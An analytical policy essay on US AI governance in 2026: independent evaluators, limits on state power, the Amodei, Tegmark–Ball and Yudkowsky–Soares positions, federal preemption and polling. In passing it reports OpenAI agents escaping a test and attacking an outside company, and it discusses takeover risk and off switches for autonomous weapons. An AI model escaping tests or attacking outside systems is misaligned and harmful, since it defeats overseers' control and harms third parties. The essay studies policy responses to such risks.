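Stout compares private evaluators of AI to credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated. An evaluator that wants to keep a customer has a reason to be lenient. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Illinois forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer apart from the fee, which must not depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but the developer still hires the auditor and may choose someone else next year.

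Anthropic calls this risk "evaluator shopping". It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigor of their public reasoning and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Developers could pay into a common fund, so no evaluator would depend on one customer. An evaluator would gain much less from being lenient if the developer could not choose its evaluator or stop the payments. Evaluators might still hope for a job at the developer, so Anthropic also proposes waiting periods before they could take one.

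Random assignment works only if there are enough good evaluators to choose from. Many of the people with the relevant expertise work at the companies, and a government agency that wanted to do the evaluations itself would have to compete for them.

An independent audit may also fail to assess how dangerous a developer's models are. The Illinois audit covers whether the developer complied with the law and has adequate internal controls to ensure compliance. A company with a weak safety framework could pass if it followed that framework faithfully. Anthropic's evaluator would have to say whether it agreed with the company about how dangerous the models were. That judgment is more useful to the public but much harder to establish.

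### How a government could abuse a blocking power

A government that can block dangerous models might also block a model because its developer criticizes the government or refuses to help with surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its contract terms. A safety agency under the same president could find a technical reason to delay the company's next model. Developers might then drop limits on government use of their models before anyone threatened them, which would leave the public with less protection from the state.

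To guard against this, Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on violations listed in the law and require it to hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard. Under one option, the agency would need a court's approval for every penalty, though it might be able to impose a temporary ban first if a catastrophe seemed imminent. A developer that considered a penalty unfair could also get a quick review by a judge.

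Amodei's supporters can also point out that the government already has powers with fewer limits. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A law that required published evidence and equal treatment might improve on that, but only if it replaced or restricted the older powers. Otherwise, an official who could not justify a ban under the new law might use export controls or a supply chain designation instead.

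The defenses also depend on judges who are willing to question the agency. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. LawAI observes that the majority deferred to the Pentagon on whether the risk was significant and whether national security required the exclusion. A court might defer in the same way to a safety agency that claimed to have found a catastrophic risk, especially if the evidence was classified. Better tests would also help, because a judge can more easily recognize a political decision when independent scientists can repeat the test and get a different result.

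## How the disagreement shapes policy proposals

AI policy proposals differ so widely because their supporters disagree about three things: whether researchers will solve alignment in time, whether companies will restrain themselves, and whether people can trust the state with more power. Someone who is optimistic about all three has little reason to want new laws. Someone who trusts companies but not the state will want limits on police and intelligence agencies, and few rules for developers. People who doubt all three have the hardest task, because they need a government strong enough to restrain companies and something to restrain that government.

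In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asks Congress for light national rules. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to prepare to regulate but do little regulating yet. Amodei wants binding rules for both developers and the state. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to halt superintelligence development. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, debated such a ban on a podcast in late 2025 (transcribed in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

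The White House does not answer the three questions directly, so the table gives the answers under which its requests make sense.

| Proposal | Will researchers solve alignment in time? | Will companies restrain themselves? | Can people trust the state with more power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework: light national rules | Probably, or the danger is small | Mostly | Yes for searches, no for pressure on speech |
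| EFF: warrants, and freedom to release models | Not the main issue | Not the main issue | No |
| Ball: lawsuits first, standards later | Loss of control is very unlikely anyway | Yes, if a model seemed able to overthrow the government | No, a licensing agency could lead to tyranny |
| Winter and Bullock: prepare now, regulate later | Too uncertain to rely on | For now, if they have to disclose risks | With information and expertise, but not wider emergency powers |
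| Amodei: binding tests and new civil liberties | Possibly, with more time | Not reliably | Only for listed dangers, with new limits elsewhere |
| Tegmark: proof of safety before release | Not at the current pace | No, since they can misjudge the danger | Yes, as with medicines |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: an international halt | No | No | Enough to enforce the halt |

### Light rules for companies, none for searches

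The White House framework is four pages long. It contains more than two dozen recommendations, none of which Congress has to follow (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). They cover children's safety, electricity prices near data centers, jobs and limits on state AI laws. The White House also warns against vague standards and open-ended liability (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It opposes creating a federal body to write AI rules.

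The National AI Framework asks Congress to limit the state in one way, by stopping officials from pressuring AI companies to restrict speech for political reasons. But Ali Feroz Ansari, the founder of Plaintiff Ops, points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* that the framework never mentions the Fourth Amendment. If officials might abuse their influence over what AI companies let people say, they might also abuse AI that searches people's records.

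Ansari is most concerned about reverse searches, in which police start with a place, a picture or a search term and work back to a person. He wants Congress to require a judge's approval at each stage, allow such searches only for serious felonies and make police delete data they collected unlawfully. Under the approval rule, officers in the Virginia robbery case would have had to return to a judge each time they wanted more of Google's data.

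He wrote before the Supreme Court decided that case, when commentators expected a narrow ruling. The justices gave location records more protection than those commentators predicted, but most of his criticism still stands because the Court did not set rules for facial recognition. At least 18 of 24 federal agencies in a 2020 survey were using the technology.

### Rules for both companies and the state

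Amodei described the dangers in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. They included biological weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and a repressive state armed with powerful AI. His June essay on policy combines aviation-style testing for developers with four protections against the state:

- Congress would stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance.
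- Neither the military nor the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.
- Autonomous weapons used abroad would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior human commanders.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The rule for weapons abroad needs both law and research. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Congress could require such safeguards, but engineers would have to build a weapon that recognized a genuine court order and followed it even if its commander objected. Building one is an alignment problem, and civil-liberties advocates have as much reason as anyone to want it solved.

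The right to equally capable AI would help a business owner contest a fine, but it would not help a woman who never learns that an agency is analyzing her location records. It would also create customers for companies like Anthropic.

EFF and the Brennan Center want a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches, but Amodei's list does not include one. They may also worry about his proposed coalition of democracies, which would share advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. Its members would also share intelligence that AI helped them collect. Unless the coalition had rules against it, an American agency might receive information about Americans that it could not lawfully have collected itself.

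He writes that governments may need stricter measures than the ones he proposes now if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock start from four premises. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Agencies need years to hire experts and learn how to test models, so they can't wait until the danger is obvious.

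They therefore want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, evaluate models, help companies guard against theft and recruit far more technical staff. These measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow developers down. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, since they think even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. Some invented numbers show their reasoning. Suppose a program costs $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of working. If it works, it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point:

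0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $5 billion

The expected benefit is five times the cost. But the same calculation could justify almost any precaution, including Bostrom's cameras, if expense were the only drawback. Winter and Bullock at first count harm to innovation as the only other serious drawback. They later treat the danger of government abuse as a reason not to ask for wider emergency powers, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning.

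They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that have passed a test of whether they reliably refuse illegal orders. Such a law would help a vendor in Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon could hardly exclude a company for training its model to do what the law required. But it would not stop surveillance that is already legal, and none of their proposed measures limits the data agencies may buy.

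The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its best system. Winter and Bullock would also let an agency update such definitions, since a legislature might take many months to do it. This could divide the two camps, because it makes it harder for developers to stay under a threshold but also lets officials extend their authority to smaller laboratories without a public vote.

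Amodei's views were close to theirs until he decided that disclosure laws were no longer enough. Winter and Bullock mention that such disagreements could be settled in advance by passing a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could create a power to block models that takes effect only after an AI system escapes from a test and attacks an outside company, a condition that OpenAI's agents would have met in July.

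### Halting development

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think preparation is enough, because they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on their book's website, they describe meeting policymakers in Washington who assume that AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They write that nearly everyone in power imagines "that somebody else is going to solve the issue." These are anecdotes from two campaigners, and the page dates from 2025, before California's law took effect and before the breach of Hugging Face. But Yudkowsky and Soares identify a real danger in relying on either science or law, since the people working on one may be counting on the other.

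If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about alignment, company promises and evaluators' reports are of little use, and only a worldwide halt would work. Governments would have to monitor chips around the world to enforce it. ICE and the intelligence agencies could still use existing models during a halt, so someone who mainly fears the state would accept much more enforcement without gaining any protection from surveillance.

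### Where Tegmark and Ball disagree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that a careless definition might ban a system that solved famous mathematical problems and sped up science without threatening anyone. He also argued that researchers would need to build at least parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe, and that under a ban only a government-approved monopoly could do so.

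Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and each company would have to convince independent experts that its system was very unlikely to cause them. He compared this to the approval of medicines and cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had injured more than 100,000 American babies. The true history is better evidence for approval before release, because a US regulator refused to approve the drug and most of its victims, who numbered in the thousands, were born in other countries.

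Their estimates of the risk are very far apart. Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark thought that without regulation, people would lose control with a probability of over 90 percent. Suppose they agreed that a new regulator would halve this risk but add one percentage point to the chance of tyranny, and that both outcomes were equally bad:

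| | Ball | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the regulator | 0.01% | 90% |
| Reduction in that risk | 0.005 points | 45 points |
| Added risk of tyranny | 1 point | 1 point |

By Ball's figures, the regulator would do 200 times as much harm as good, while by Tegmark's it would do far more good than harm. Anyone who put the risk from AI above 2 percent would want this regulator. But if it added ten percentage points to the chance of tyranny instead of one, that threshold would rise to 20 percent, so whether someone supports the regulator depends as much on their beliefs about the state as on their beliefs about AI.

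Ball most fears tyranny, in which a small group controls a powerful technology and rules over a large underclass, and he thinks licensing would make this more likely. He also doubts that a regulator would limit itself to catastrophic risks. If it could also consider lost jobs, people whose work AI threatened would use it to block useful models.

Ball and Tegmark came closest to agreeing on a very narrow test. Ball said he would oppose a law that had the Supreme Court vote on each new model, but he would not worry about the outcome if the court asked only whether the model was likely to take over the world. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, that companies show their systems won't overthrow the government. Amodei tries to limit a regulator's scope in a similar way by listing four dangers, but a later Congress could add to the list.

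Ball also expected that leading companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, and would call the government instead. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits his view of the companies. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on that restraint, because the attack did not depend on any decision to release a model. But the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic supports his fear of what officials might do with more power over AI companies.

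### Federal preemption of state laws

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them. If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require a report within 24 hours only if the federal rule were a floor. Even then, a state that allowed 15 days would have to accept the shorter federal deadline.

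In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage such laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes his December 2025 order, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, says that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

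States may yield to legal or political pressure without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version drops important testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

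Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That concern is reasonable for laws on everyday uses of AI but weak for California's main safety duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

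Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually regulate frontier models, but they think Congress should write its own rules before it overrides state rules. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law, so if it canceled state rules without replacing them, the gap might last for years.

The main bill in the House has moved toward their position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which 203 state legislators opposed. Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo audits, report incidents and disclose risks, and would bar states from adding duties for developers in those areas. States could still regulate people and organizations that use AI. Ansari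 worries that preemption could cancel state limits on geofence warrants and facial recognition, but those limits would probably survive under this bill because police are users of AI rather than developers.

On November 19 Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor. This raises the question of who decides which law is more protective if, for example, a state sets a shorter deadline for reports but requires them for fewer kinds of incident. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and she may go ahead without him.

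U.S. governors take a middle position. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want the federal government to handle national and international risks while states keep control over AI use in areas they already oversee.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that neither Butler nor Fiefia expects a comprehensive AI law within a year.

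### What the public wants

Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI, but polls show less about which kind they want. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Support had risen six points since December 2025 and included 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans. "More regulation" could mean safety tests, protection for workers or limits on the police, so people who disagree about policy could give the same answer.

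The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults in an Associated Press-NORC Center poll said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These answers show that loss of control worries the public, not just researchers. But people could call several goals important without choosing between them, so the poll does not measure how much innovation they would give up.

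Neither result measures support for limits on the government's own use of AI. Butler believes that voters increasingly connect AI with surveillance, and he points to anger about Flock's cameras. He may be right, but this is an advocate's impression. Navigator's most relevant finding is that Americans trust independent experts to regulate AI more than they trust the government or the industry. This fits proposals for outside evaluators, although experts would still need the government's help to penalize a company that ignored them.

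### Measures both sides could accept

Some measures make sense whichever of the three predictions turns out to be right. Research on testing is the least controversial. A technical optimist wants it because it helps developers find failures, and a civil-liberties advocate can use better tests to challenge an agency's claims about its software. According to Winter and Bullock, hardly anyone publicly opposes more investment in testing. Yet the US government's testing center gets about a tenth as much money as its British counterpart, so low priority seems to be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Yudkowsky and Soares would object if governments treated testing research as a substitute for a halt. Tegmark and Ball also both want safety standards, though Ball would develop them more slowly.

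Incident reporting also has wide support. Amodei wants it, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its rules, and Trahan's revised bill would expand reporting. EFF defends the freedom to release models, but that does not conflict with a duty to report an escape afterwards. The White House is the most important possible opponent, given its letter about Utah's bill. But that bill included several other duties, so the letter does not show that the White House would reject reporting alone. Civil-liberties advocates would gain more if agencies also had to report serious failures of the AI they use, such as a faulty match that led to an arrest.

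Employees can reveal dangers that companies leave out of their reports. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who tell the government about a substantial danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Companies may worry that such a law would expose trade secrets and invite frivolous lawsuits. Congress could reduce the risk to trade secrets by covering only disclosures to an agency that can keep them secure.

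It should also be possible to agree on requiring warrants for bought data, because this would not slow AI research or prevent a company from releasing a model. EFF and Amodei both want Congress to adopt this requirement, and the House voted to do so in 2024. Opposition comes mainly from people who worry about losing intelligence and from agencies that would lose a cheap source of information. Democratic control of Congress does not guarantee a different result, since some senior Democrats have resisted new limits on surveillance. But Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to investigate both how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI surveillance tools, so the next Congress may examine the two problems together.
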